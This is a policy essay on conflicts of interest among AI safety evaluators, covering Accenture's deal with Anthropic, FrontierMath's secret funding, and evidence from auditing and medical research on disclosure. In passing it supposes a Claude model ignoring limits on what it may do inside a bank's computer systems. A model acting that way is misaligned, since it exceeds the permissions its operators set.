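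In its release, Accenture promised "a dedicated team" for the evaluations. This could be a useful safeguard if the team's members never work on selling Claude, earn no bonuses from its sales, and report to someone with no responsibility for those sales. Accenture didn't say whether the team meets any of these conditions. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, so the head of the evaluation business has a senior job in the firm that earns money from Claude.

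Suppose Faculty finds that a new Claude model sometimes ignores limits on what it may do inside a bank's computer systems. Several banks postpone their plans to use it, and Accenture loses the fees it would have earned for installing it, without Anthropic having to threaten anyone.

Other professions cap the share of a firm's revenue that can come from one client, but such a cap would miss this conflict. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic paid it $1 billion a year for evaluations, that would be 1.4% of the total, far below a limit of 10% or 15%. A cap on payments from Anthropic also wouldn't count the money Accenture earns from clients who adopt Claude.

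Accenture also has reasons to be strict. If it installs Claude for a bank and Claude then does serious damage, the bank may blame Accenture, which has about 9,000 clients and a reputation to protect. It has little reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, since it made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before its Anthropic deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But both deals give it an interest in businesses adopting AI quickly.

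On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that embedded evaluators should disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest and have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture doesn't meet the last condition, because a business group with 30,000 trained staff is clearly significant.

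Anthropic set out its own conditions a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In the same post, it named Accenture as one of its evaluators. A firm as large as Accenture might meet these conditions and still lose a good deal of business if its report put customers off Claude.

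David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among the critics who had questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic could avoid many personal ties by choosing a firm from outside the small research community, since most of Accenture's roughly 799,000 employees have presumably never worked or lived with an AI researcher. However, it accepted a large commercial tie to the firm.

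Some personal ties may remain, because Faculty has tested models for several leading AI developers and its specialists probably know people there. Replacing Accenture with another big consultancy might not remove the commercial tie either, since Anthropic also has partnerships with Deloitte and PwC. The problem may also spread to other developers, since Anthropic said Accenture would work with them "in similar capacities", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

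### Why the evaluator's duty might stay the same

If an evaluator owes disclosure to the people who rely on its findings, it still has that duty after it tells the developer, even if the developer says nothing. A hospital deciding whether to use Claude doesn't learn about Accenture's other business just because Anthropic knows about it. In *Halliburton v Chubb*, Chubb knew about the arbitrator's second appointment because it had made it, but the arbitrator still had a duty to tell Halliburton.

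A developer's silence is poor evidence that a tie is harmless, since a developer has little reason to draw attention to a tie in its favour. And if the evaluator and the developer could each leave disclosure to the other, readers might not learn of the tie from either.

Evaluators usually know their own ties best. Accenture can find out which of its staff sell Claude and how it calculates their bonuses. An evaluator with a friend at OpenAI knows how close the two are, but OpenAI may not know that they have met.

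A developer knows more about some ties than the evaluation organisation does. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's questions about employment miss pending job offers. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company and starts an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister, who still works there, offers him a job at four times his salary. The company knows about the offer, but in a larger evaluation organisation, the evaluator's manager might not.

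Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows evaluators' donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Here too, the developer may know more than the evaluator, because a private company keeps a list of its shareholders, while an evaluator may know only what its donors choose to tell it. So the claim that evaluators know their own ties best supports requiring them to disclose most ties, but the same reasoning supports a separate duty on developers to report job offers and shareholdings.

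### Knowledge, publicity and contracts

Someone might argue that the responsibility is Anthropic's, because it chose Accenture knowing about the Claude business. This matters for fairness between the two companies, since Anthropic couldn't reasonably use a deal it had signed itself as grounds for dismissing a harsh report from Accenture.

Readers are no better off if the developer knows about evaluators' ties but doesn't publish them. They may be worse off, because the developer can use what it knows to choose the friendliest evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' research teams and choose which OpenAI staff they speak to, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones,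 2026). It could use these powers to protect trade secrets or to keep out people it expects to be critical. Readers therefore have more reason to want to know about a team's ties when the developer has approved its members.

Accenture has a better excuse, because both companies had announced their deal nine months earlier. The day after they announced the evaluations, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment. A bank that has hired Accenture to install Claude would already know that the two companies do business. So the companies weren't hiding the business group, and their silence did less harm than silence about a secret payment would have.

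A reader of a safety report will search for a tie only if she already suspects one. If she does search, she will learn that the business group exists but not whether the evaluators' pay depends on it. Accenture could tell her both in two sentences. When a tie is already public, an evaluator can disclose it briefly, but it still has a reason to do so.

A contract that requires secrecy raises a harder problem, because the evaluator has made a promise. Developers have some good reasons to ask for such promises. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators' findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. However, ties are rarely trade secrets. A rival couldn't build a better model by knowing that an evaluator's husband works at OpenAI. An evaluator who knew about the tie when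 she signed is also responsible for having agreed to the secrecy clause.

The developer may also control what the evaluator publishes. Reuters saw at least one contract whose wording can bar an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators.

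Anthropic is turning its arrangements with outside evaluators into a three-tier system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. First-tier evaluators, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly challenge. METR, in the third tier, has employee-like access and similar publication rights. Anthropic said its partnerships with other evaluators were at an early stage and came with more limited rights.

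An evaluator isn't to blame if a developer deletes its disclosure from a report, but it is partly to blame for the omission if it then lets the developer publish the report under the evaluator's name. Who controls publication affects what the evaluator can do about a conflict, but readers need to know about the conflict either way.

### FrontierMath and the secrecy clause

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath test. Their contract kept secret both OpenAI's funding and its access to much of the dataset. Epoch AI's first paper on the test didn't mention OpenAI, and an acknowledgement was added only when the secrecy ended in December 2024.

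By then the mathematicians had already written many of the problems. In January 2025, after a LessWrong post criticised the arrangement, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu explained in a reply that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI developer was providing money, but hadn't told all of them or named the company. A mathematician who objected to helping OpenAI therefore had no chance to refuse.

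Besiroglu called this a mistake and wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness with its contributors a condition of the agreement. In future, Epoch AI would try to tell contributors at the start who was paying, who could see the data and how they would use it. It also began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

Epoch AI treated agreeing to the secrecy clause as its own error, although it could have defended itself by pointing out that the contract forbade it to speak. This supports the view that such a clause doesn't end an evaluator's duty to disclose. Epoch AI's promise was fairly weak, though, because an organisation that will "try" to be open can still sign a similar contract if the money is good enough.

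If Epoch AI had insisted on openness, OpenAI might have refused to pay, and other researchers would have lost a useful test. As a compromise, Epoch AI could have asked for permission to tell every contributor in confidence, and to write in its paper that an AI developer had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. OpenAI could then have kept its name and the timing of its announcement secret for a few more weeks.

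OpenAI also had duties. Only OpenAI could release Epoch AI from the clause, and it could have done so as soon as the mathematicians started work. It also used the test to advertise a new model. A company that announces a record score on a test it paid for should disclose the payment and its access to the answers in the same announcement.

### What arbitration and auditing rules require

In arbitration, both the arbitrator and the parties have to report ties to each other, and neither can rely on the other's silence. Under the International Bar Association's 2024 guidelines, a party must tell the arbitrator, the other side and any institution that runs the case about its direct or indirect relationships with the arbitrator. It must do so on its own initiative and as early as possible, after making reasonable enquiries. The arbitrator must make enquiries too, and can't use ignorance of a tie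 as an excuse if she made none.

A developer that followed this rule would check its contracts, job offers and shareholder list for links to the evaluator before the work began. It would then send what it found to the evaluation organisation and mention any material tie when it announced the evaluation. The check would reveal the pending job offer in Bak-Coleman's example, which an evaluator might be embarrassed to report.

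The guidelines also state that a failure to disclose doesn't necessarily mean a conflict exists. The same caution applies to Anthropic and Accenture. The missing sentence in their press releases is a reason to ask about safeguards, but it doesn't show that either company expected a lenient evaluation. The people who wrote the releases may simply have been thinking about publicity.

US audit rules put the burden on the auditor, even if the company's managers already know everything. Rule 3526 comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the board that Congress created after Enron. Before an audit firm accepts a new client, and at least once a year afterwards, it must take these steps:

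1. It describes in writing all its relationships with the company, or with people who oversee the company's financial reporting, that may reasonably be thought to bear on its independence.
2. It sends this description to the company's audit committee, a group of directors who are independent of the managers.
3. It discusses with the committee how the relationships could affect its independence, and keeps a record of the discussion.

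In the yearly version, the firm must also confirm in writing that it is independent.

The rule is based on the assumption that the managers who hired the auditor are the wrong people to judge its ties. If one manager buys consulting from a firm and another hires the same firm as auditor, both may be happy with the arrangement. The independent directors may not know about it until the auditor writes to them. Accenture could send a similar letter to Anthropic's board, listing its work on Claude and any people who do both jobs.

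This would be a real check on executives, but the public wouldn't see the letter. Audit committees act for shareholders, who usually want accurate accounts. An AI developer's shareholders might want an accurate safety report too, since a disaster would cost them money, but they also profit from an early release. People outside the company bear some of the risk without sharing the profit. An evaluator that adopted the PCAOB's procedure should therefore also publish a version of the letter with private details removed.

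An audit committee can't excuse every conflict either, since it has no power to waive the Sarbanes–Oxley Act's limits on consulting.

### Why the developer can't consent for the public

Waiving an objection means giving up one's own protection. If an evaluator used to work for a rival, Anthropic can accept the risk that she will be too harsh, since Anthropic would suffer most from that. But if an evaluator's employer earns money from Claude, she may be too lenient, which puts the people who rely on her report at risk. Anthropic can hardly waive the objection for them, just as a man who hires his brother to survey the house he is selling can hardly waive the buyer's objection.

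Arbitration's 30-day limit on objections can also apply to ties a party never heard about, because the 2024 guidelines presume that a party knows whatever a reasonable enquiry would have revealed. That is fair to a company that has lawyers and a stake in the dispute. Accenture's work on Claude would probably count as known under this rule, because anyone who looked would find it. But applying the rule to the public would be unreasonable, since most people whom a dangerous model could harm have no lawyer watching for conflicts.

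Some readers can consent for themselves. A bank that knows about Accenture's business with Anthropic may decide to trust the report anyway, perhaps because it plans to run its own tests. But it can't accept the risk for its customers, or for strangers who would suffer if criminals used the model to attack a power company. A public body might be able to approve an exception on everyone's behalf if a legislature gave it that power. It would then have to explain why the evaluator's skills outweighed the conflict, and a developer that says nothing gives no such explanation.

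### Four kinds of silence

The developer may say nothing because it doesn't know about the conflict. Suppose an evaluator is about to test an OpenAI model that one of her closest friends helped build, and OpenAI doesn't know they are friends. Whoever chose her didn't know either, and the friendship isn't public, so two possible excuses for not disclosing it don't apply. She should tell her organisation before she starts. It can move her to other work, or limit her role and describe the friendship in the report without naming anyone.

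She has less reason to tell OpenAI about the friendship. But if her partner worked at Anthropic, she should tell OpenAI before seeing any secrets.

OpenAI can't report a friendship it doesn't know about, but it has a duty to make reasonable enquiries. According to Reuters, developers and evaluators have discussed letting the developer's employees observe embedded evaluation teams, and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at once. These measures would protect developers against evaluators' ties to rivals. A developer willing to take such measures could also ask evaluators about ties that favour it, and search its own records for job offers to them.

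Accenture's case is different because Anthropic knew and said nothing. Accenture should still disclose its Claude business in every public report on Anthropic's models, next to the findings. An invented statement shows what readers would need:

> Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. The evaluators do not work on those projects, and their pay does not depend on them. A reviewer from another organisation checked the conclusions and could have published any disagreement.

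If the second sentence wouldn't be true, Accenture should change how it runs the team before it accepts more work. If it can't, it should decline to make general judgments about Claude's safety. It could still run tests with fixed scoring rules, where its commercial interest could influence the result less.

The open letter's conditions imply that Accenture should decline the whole job, which is the safer position as long as Anthropic can find other evaluators for the same tasks. METR already has employee-like access to Anthropic, but it is small, and Anthropic can reasonably say that it needs more people than the nonprofits can supply. Accenture's evaluations would be easier to trust if METR independently examined some of the same questions and published any differences.

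Anthropic, too, should mention the business group whenever it cites Accenture's findings, because many people will learn about them from Anthropic rather than from Accenture. OpenAI accepted something close to this principle in September, when it said that developers and assessors should agree on the scope of a test beforehand and disclose methods and conflicts.

In the third case, the developer forbids disclosure, and the evaluator should try to get the ban removed before signing. The Hugging Face investigation is a useful model because METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work even though OpenAI could redact other information. An evaluator could add its own ties to the list of things it may always disclose. If the developer has a right to approve the report, the two should agree on the exact wording of the disclosure before testing starts, when neither knows whether the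 result will be good.

If the developer still refuses, the evaluator should decline the work when the tie is material. The International Bar Association's rule for arbitrators leads to the same answer. An evaluator who discovers the tie halfway through should ask for permission to disclose it, and withdraw if the developer says no. She must still keep the developer's technical secrets, and can agree to say only that she has stopped work. Losing the evaluator may do serious harm if nobody else can do the test. But an evaluator who leaves a material tie out of her report knowingly gives readers more confidence in it than they should have.

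Secrecy is easier to justify when only the developer will rely on the result. METR did all its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, which gave it no right or responsibility to report its findings outside the companies. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that, for this reason, nobody should think it had "audited" either model. This sensibly limited what the public expected of it.

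However, a private test can easily end up reassuring the public. OpenAI said in its public GPT-4 report that it had given early access to the Alignment Research Center, the organisation where METR began. Readers could have mistaken an informal trial for an outside check. A developer that wants to keep an evaluator's ties secret should keep the evaluation private too, and not use the evaluator's name to make its model seem safer.

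In the fourth case, the developer says that there is no conflict. If this is false, it does more harm than saying nothing. In the earlier example, the hospital needed the chance of danger to be below 25%. After a "safe" verdict, that chance was 20% if the evaluator had no ties and 34% if she had a close friend on the team.

A hospital that hears nothing about ties might think evaluators with and without ties are equally common. It would then put the chance of danger at 35 / (35 + 87.5), or about 29%, and decline the model. But if the developer falsely says the evaluator has no conflict and the hospital believes it, the hospital will use the 20% figure and adopt a model it would otherwise have rejected.

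The evaluator should ask the developer to correct the statement, and should publish its own account of the tie. If its contract prevents this, the evaluator should withdraw from the evaluation and ask the developer to stop citing its work. Staying quiet is harder to excuse here than in the second case, because the evaluator knows readers have received false information about the tie.

Sometimes the developer and evaluator will honestly disagree about whether a tie is a conflict. Anthropic might think, for example, that a separate team at Accenture removes the problem, while many readers would not. A statement of "no conflicts" may also mean only that the form the evaluator filled in had no question about the tie. Both companies can avoid this argument by disclosing the tie and the safeguards and letting readers judge them. A developer that has already made a false or misleading denial should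 correct it where it appeared, since few people who read a press release will also read the evaluator's report.

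## Evidence on bias and on the effects of disclosure

People who disagree about evaluators' ties often disagree about facts: whether payment changes findings, whether experts favour people they know, and whether readers who know about a tie can correct for it. Most of the evidence comes from other professions, such as auditing and medicine.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that are likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Under the system's formal safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate if its reports were inaccurate.

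Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in an experiment with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the others as they were. The new system changed four things:

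1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually less than it cost to take the measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

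Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles such as soot, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

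Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by 81%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

This experiment is strong evidence that evaluators can become biased when the companies they assess choose and pay them, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. It is weaker evidence for a pooled fund alone. The researchers introduced all four changes together and couldn't measure the effect of each, though they had some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also thought the changes depended on each other, since without repeat readings, for example, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. An AI evaluation fund that chose and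 paid evaluators but never checked their work would leave out half of what Duflo and colleagues tested.

The effect would probably be smaller in AI evaluation. Audits in Gujarat were so cheap that some auditors probably took no readings at all, whereas an AI evaluator that invented data would risk its public reputation. But someone else could repeat a pollution auditor's measurements within a couple of weeks. An AI evaluator has more room for judgment and is less likely to face such a check.

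The Gujarat regulator already knew that auditors had a conflict of interest because the plants paid them. It believed the audits were too inaccurate to use against polluters, and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Like the hospital that distrusted every verdict from an evaluator with a friend on the team, the regulator was not misled, but it had no audits it could act on.

### Who pays for medical trials

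Medical researchers have compared far more studies than this, though without random assignment. In a 2017 Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the research on a medical question, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Like earlier reviews, theirs found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices favoured the sponsor's product more often than other studies did.

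*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives figures for 409 influential trials funded at least partly by industry. Results favoured the industry product in 279 of the 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry and in 85 of the 106 (80%) that also had other funders. The gap between trials with and without an author who worked in industry was similar. The gap between trials in which only industry staff analysed the data and the rest was smaller and could have been due to chance.

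These differences don't prove that money changed anyone's judgment. A company may pay the whole cost of a trial when it is already confident in the drug, and look for partners when it isn't. It can also report honest results that favour its drug because the test was unhelpful, for instance because it compared the drug with a weak alternative. Who employed the analysts made little difference, which fits this explanation, since the design of a trial may matter more than who does the statistics.

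The same could happen in AI evaluation. If OpenAI chooses which risks an outside evaluator examines, the evaluator may report every result accurately and still leave readers with too favourable a picture. Evaluators therefore need to disclose who chose the tests as well as who paid for them.

### Expertise and bias in grant review

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asks committees of scientists to score grant applications. A reviewer who works on the same topic as an applicant may judge the application more accurately than anyone else on the committee. She may also favour it, because more money for her topic helps her own career or because she already believes in that approach.

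A reviewer may be biased towards applications in her own field, but she may also be better informed about them. Both effects make her more likely to support good applications in that field, so they are hard to tell apart. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, separated them by looking at the quality of the research as well as the committees' decisions. Bias alone should help applications in a reviewer's field whether they are good or bad, while better information alone should help good applications and hurt bad ones.

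Li found that reviewers were biased in favour of projects in their own area but were also better at judging the quality of those projects. Love reported in *When the Experts Are Biased* that, in an early version of the study, each additional permanent committee member with a connection to the applicant's work raised the chance of funding by 3%. The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so Li warned that choosing only impartial reviewers might lead to worse decisions.

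This finding supports METR's practice of weighing skill against bias, but the margin was small. A safeguard that removed some of the bias and kept the knowledge would do better than either extreme. NIH reviewers sit on committees with colleagues who can disagree with them, whereas an AI evaluator may be the only person who understands a test. Li studied closeness to a research topic, not friendships or marriages, which add bias without necessarily adding knowledge.

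Experts don't always favour work close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) describes an experiment in which reviewers didn't know who had applied. Those who worked closest to the topic gave the harshest scores, perhaps because they noticed faults that others missed. A former OpenAI engineer might likewise be the toughest judge of OpenAI's safeguards, because she knows where they tend to fail.

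Even a small bias can change how people behave before an evaluation begins. Li told Love that researchers who expect a committee to be biased against their field may put less effort into their work. A developer that expects a lenient evaluator might similarly spend less on safety before the test.

### Auditors who went to the same university

*Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?* (Guan, Su and colleagues, 2016) examines a weaker kind of tie. It uses data from China and counts an auditor as connected to a company if the auditor attended the same university as one of its executives, whether or not the two knew each other.

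Connected auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially if the company was in financial trouble. Companies with connected auditors also made more use of accounting entries that depend on managers' judgment and can make profits look larger, and they were more likely to admit later that they had overstated their profits. The favourable opinions alone might mean that the auditors knew these companies better and had good reason to trust them, but if inside knowledge had led to better opinions, fewer companies should have needed to correct their profits.

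Share prices responded less to the profits that these companies announced, possibly because investors noticed the bias and trusted the figures less. Connected auditors also earned higher fees, so money may have contributed to the bias.

The study counts against the view that ordinary familiarity is harmless. The table of six ties in the earlier discussion of familiarity required no notice for meeting an engineer on a conference panel, and many of the auditors in the study may have had no closer link to the executives. However, Guan and colleagues couldn't assign auditors at random. An executive with something to hide might look for an auditor from his old university, in which case the tie would be partly a sign of trouble rather than its cause. A few close friendships might also account for most of the average effect, while auditors who had never met the executives behaved like other auditors.

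China may also be an unusual case. In CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, Donghui Wu, who co-wrote the study, described the country as an economy with weak law enforcement that depends heavily on guanxi, or networks of personal relationships. In a related study, he and his colleagues examined ties between auditors and the directors on audit committees, who are supposed to supervise the audit. They concluded from the two studies that social ties make collusion easier and reduce the quality of audits.

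The contrast with the NIH suggests that an AI evaluation organisation could sort ties by what they add to the evaluator's knowledge. A reviewer who has worked on the same disease as an applicant knows something useful about the application, while an auditor who attended the same university as a finance director learns little from this about the company's accounts. Similarly, an evaluator's experience of helping to build OpenAI's monitoring system might justify some risk of bias, but having shared a house with someone who helped build it would not.

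### What an undisclosed tie costs the reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a model is safe, before an outside evaluator tests it. The evaluator gives it a pass or a fail. The chance that the model is safe after a pass is

(0.7 × *s*) / (0.7 × *s* + 0.3 × *u*),

where *s* is the share of safe models that the evaluator passes and *u* is the share of unsafe ones. The table applies this to three invented evaluators, who each test 1,000 models, of which 700 are safe.

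| Evaluator | Safe models passed | Unsafe models passed | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, no tie | 665 (95%) | 60 (20%) | 92% | 87% |
| Expert with a tie | 665 (95%) | 150 (50%) | 82% | 81% |
| Novice, no tie | 560 (80%) | 180 (60%) | 76% | 46% |

A reader who doesn't know about the expert's tie will think a model she passed has an 8% chance of being unsafe, when the right figure is 18%.

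As in the earlier example, the expert with a tie to the developer is more useful than the novice. A pass from the novice is more reassuring than a pass from the expert only if the tie leads the expert to pass more than about 71% of unsafe models. Even then, a fail from the expert would be the better warning, because she rarely fails a safe model.

When the expert discloses her tie, the reader can reach the right figure of 82% only if disclosure doesn't change her behavior and he corrects for the tie perfectly. Experiments suggest that neither is a safe assumption.

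### Advisers who disclosed a conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested both assumptions in an experiment with jars of coins. According to the version in Cain's doctoral dissertation, the researchers recruited 147 students, made some of them advisers and asked the others to estimate how much money was in each jar. Advisers could examine a jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from a metre away but also received a written suggestion from an adviser.

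Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers were paid for their estimator's accuracy too, so they had no conflict of interest. Others earned more when the estimate was too high. In half of these cases, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
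|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which advisers exaggerated their own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict was disclosed. Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount her suggestion may inflate it to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

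The estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 and the average final estimate by $1.33, so they discounted only about two-thirds of the increase. They also varied widely in how much they discounted the suggestions, and their average error grew.

One weakness of this result is that the average estimate with a disclosed conflict was only two cents below the true average, closer than in either of the other groups. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so exaggerated advice happened to push their estimates in the right direction. Errors were still larger with disclosure because individual estimates varied so widely. To allow for the general underestimation, the researchers also measured errors against the private estimates of advisers without a conflict, and disclosure still made the errors larger.

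Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. In it, 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of houses near the university. Estimators had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for four rounds, so they had more chance to learn whether to trust that adviser. Advisers wrote out the disclosures by hand. Estimators discounted conflicted advice significantly, and this tended to make their estimates more accurate. Disclosure still reduced their earnings.

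People may not know how to use even a specific warning. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the person who made the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others got only a vague warning that the person might have wanted to influence them. Neither warning made a significant difference, and the students' answers still shifted towards the suggested numbers. An evaluator who specifies the direction of her bias gives readers better information, but they may need more help to use it.

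Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it directly alongside unbiased advice. This supports having METR give a second opinion on some of the questions Accenture examines and publish any differences. Readers could then compare the two reports instead of guessing how much Accenture's business with Anthropic affected its findings.

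The damage should be smaller among AI evaluators than among these advisers, who were anonymous students with no professional reputation to protect and no chance of being caught. An evaluator publishes under her organisation's name, and other evaluators may test the same model. But she might still feel that disclosing her friendship at the front of a report has dealt with the problem, and be less careful afterwards.

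In the worked example, suppose disclosure makes the expert with a tie slightly more lenient, so that she passes 60% of unsafe models instead of 50%. A model she passes is then 79% likely to be safe. If the reader discounts too little and assumes that she passes only 30% of unsafe models, he will estimate 88%, which is nine points too high. Without disclosure, his estimate would be ten points too high, but 30 fewer unsafe models would pass. If he instead assumes the 50% rate she had before disclosure, his estimate is 82%, only three points too high. So whether disclosure is worth having depends heavily on how well readers adjust for the tie.

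### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make people follow advice that they trust less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, showed this by asking members of the public to choose between two lotteries. Each lottery listed six small prizes, and a die roll determined which one the person won. Lottery A was clearly better, and 98% of people preferred it when nobody advised them.

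In the first experiment, 120 people each received written advice from a stranger, who handed it over and watched them choose. When the adviser had no conflict, 93% of people chose lottery A. Other advisers could win a prize only if the person chose lottery B, and most recommended it. B was chosen by 42% of people when the adviser kept the prize secret and by 76% when the adviser disclosed it on the form.

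People who received the disclosure trusted their advisers less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt uncomfortable refusing. They took the statement "I get a prize if you choose B" as a request for a favour. In a second experiment with better prizes, the difference was larger, with 30% choosing B without disclosure and 75% with it.

Later experiments tested ways to reduce the pressure:

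- When a notice from the researchers disclosed the conflict, 53% chose B, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed it in person.
- When the notice added that the adviser knew about the disclosure, 60% chose B. When it said the adviser didn't know, 43% did.
- When people chose after the adviser had left, 42% chose B with disclosure and 12% without it.
- When people who had received a disclosure chose in front of the adviser, 71% picked B. After the adviser left and they could change their minds, this fell to 41%.

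A hospital manager who reads a report in her office is under little pressure of this kind, because she has probably never met the evaluator and rejecting the report won't embarrass anyone in front of her. The results matter more inside an evaluation organisation. If an evaluator tells her manager face to face that her best friend built the model and that she would love to stay on the project, the manager may find it awkward to remove her. A written form sent to a lawyer or board member, like Open Philanthropy's list of relationships, would make refusal easier.

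Developers' staff may also feel this pressure. METR has openly said that it wants cordial relationships with companies, and a company employee who reads this might take it as an invitation to ask for gentler wording. An evaluator could reduce that risk by having someone outside the project handle comments on the draft.

### Evidence that disclosure helps

Other laboratory experiments have found fewer harmful effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced these effects in some experiments. An adviser may be more careful after a disclosure if she expects people to discover bad advice or her profession to punish it.

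However, Cain and Banker doubt that the experiments most favourable to disclosure apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratories when it makes the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically clear. Doctors' biases are usually less obvious, even to the doctors. Similarly, an AI evaluator may sincerely interpret an ambiguous result in a friend's favour, and readers who know about the friendship can't be sure that it biased the interpretation.

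*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises some of the evidence from outside the laboratory on disclosure laws for doctors. After Massachusetts required disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors, prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins fell. Doctors may have changed their behaviour because they knew somebody could read the disclosures, even if patients never did. But prescriptions fell for generic drugs as well as branded ones. If the law had only reduced the influence of companies that promote branded drugs, prescriptions for generics should have risen or stayed about the same, so something else may have changed too.

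One study found that a US federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment, but companies began paying larger sums to fewer doctors. Another found that, in states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. If disclosure discourages people from accepting free lunches but not large consulting fees, the most serious conflicts of interest will remain.

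Something similar could happen among AI evaluators. An organisation that must publish every tie might stop accepting small gifts and conference invitations from developers, since these are easy to give up and embarrassing to list. Free model access and future contracts would be much harder to give up. Assessments of whether disclosure is working should therefore look at what happens to the largest ties, not at how many evaluators report.

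Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Sah and colleagues suggested that it is popular partly because advisers like being able to continue much as before. This is a reason for suspicion when evaluators and developers both prefer disclosure to stricter rules, but readers would not necessarily be better off without it. In the first lottery experiment, people chose best when their adviser had no conflict, which is an argument for removing conflicts. Hiding conflicts would leave readers unable to protect themselves and give evaluators no reason to avoid ties.

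### What is known about AI evaluators

No published study appears to have given the same AI model to evaluators with different ties to its developer and compared their findings, so evidence about AI evaluators' own biases is mostly anecdotal. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgment calls. This admission is valuable because METR had no obvious reason to invent it, but it can cover only the influences METR noticed.

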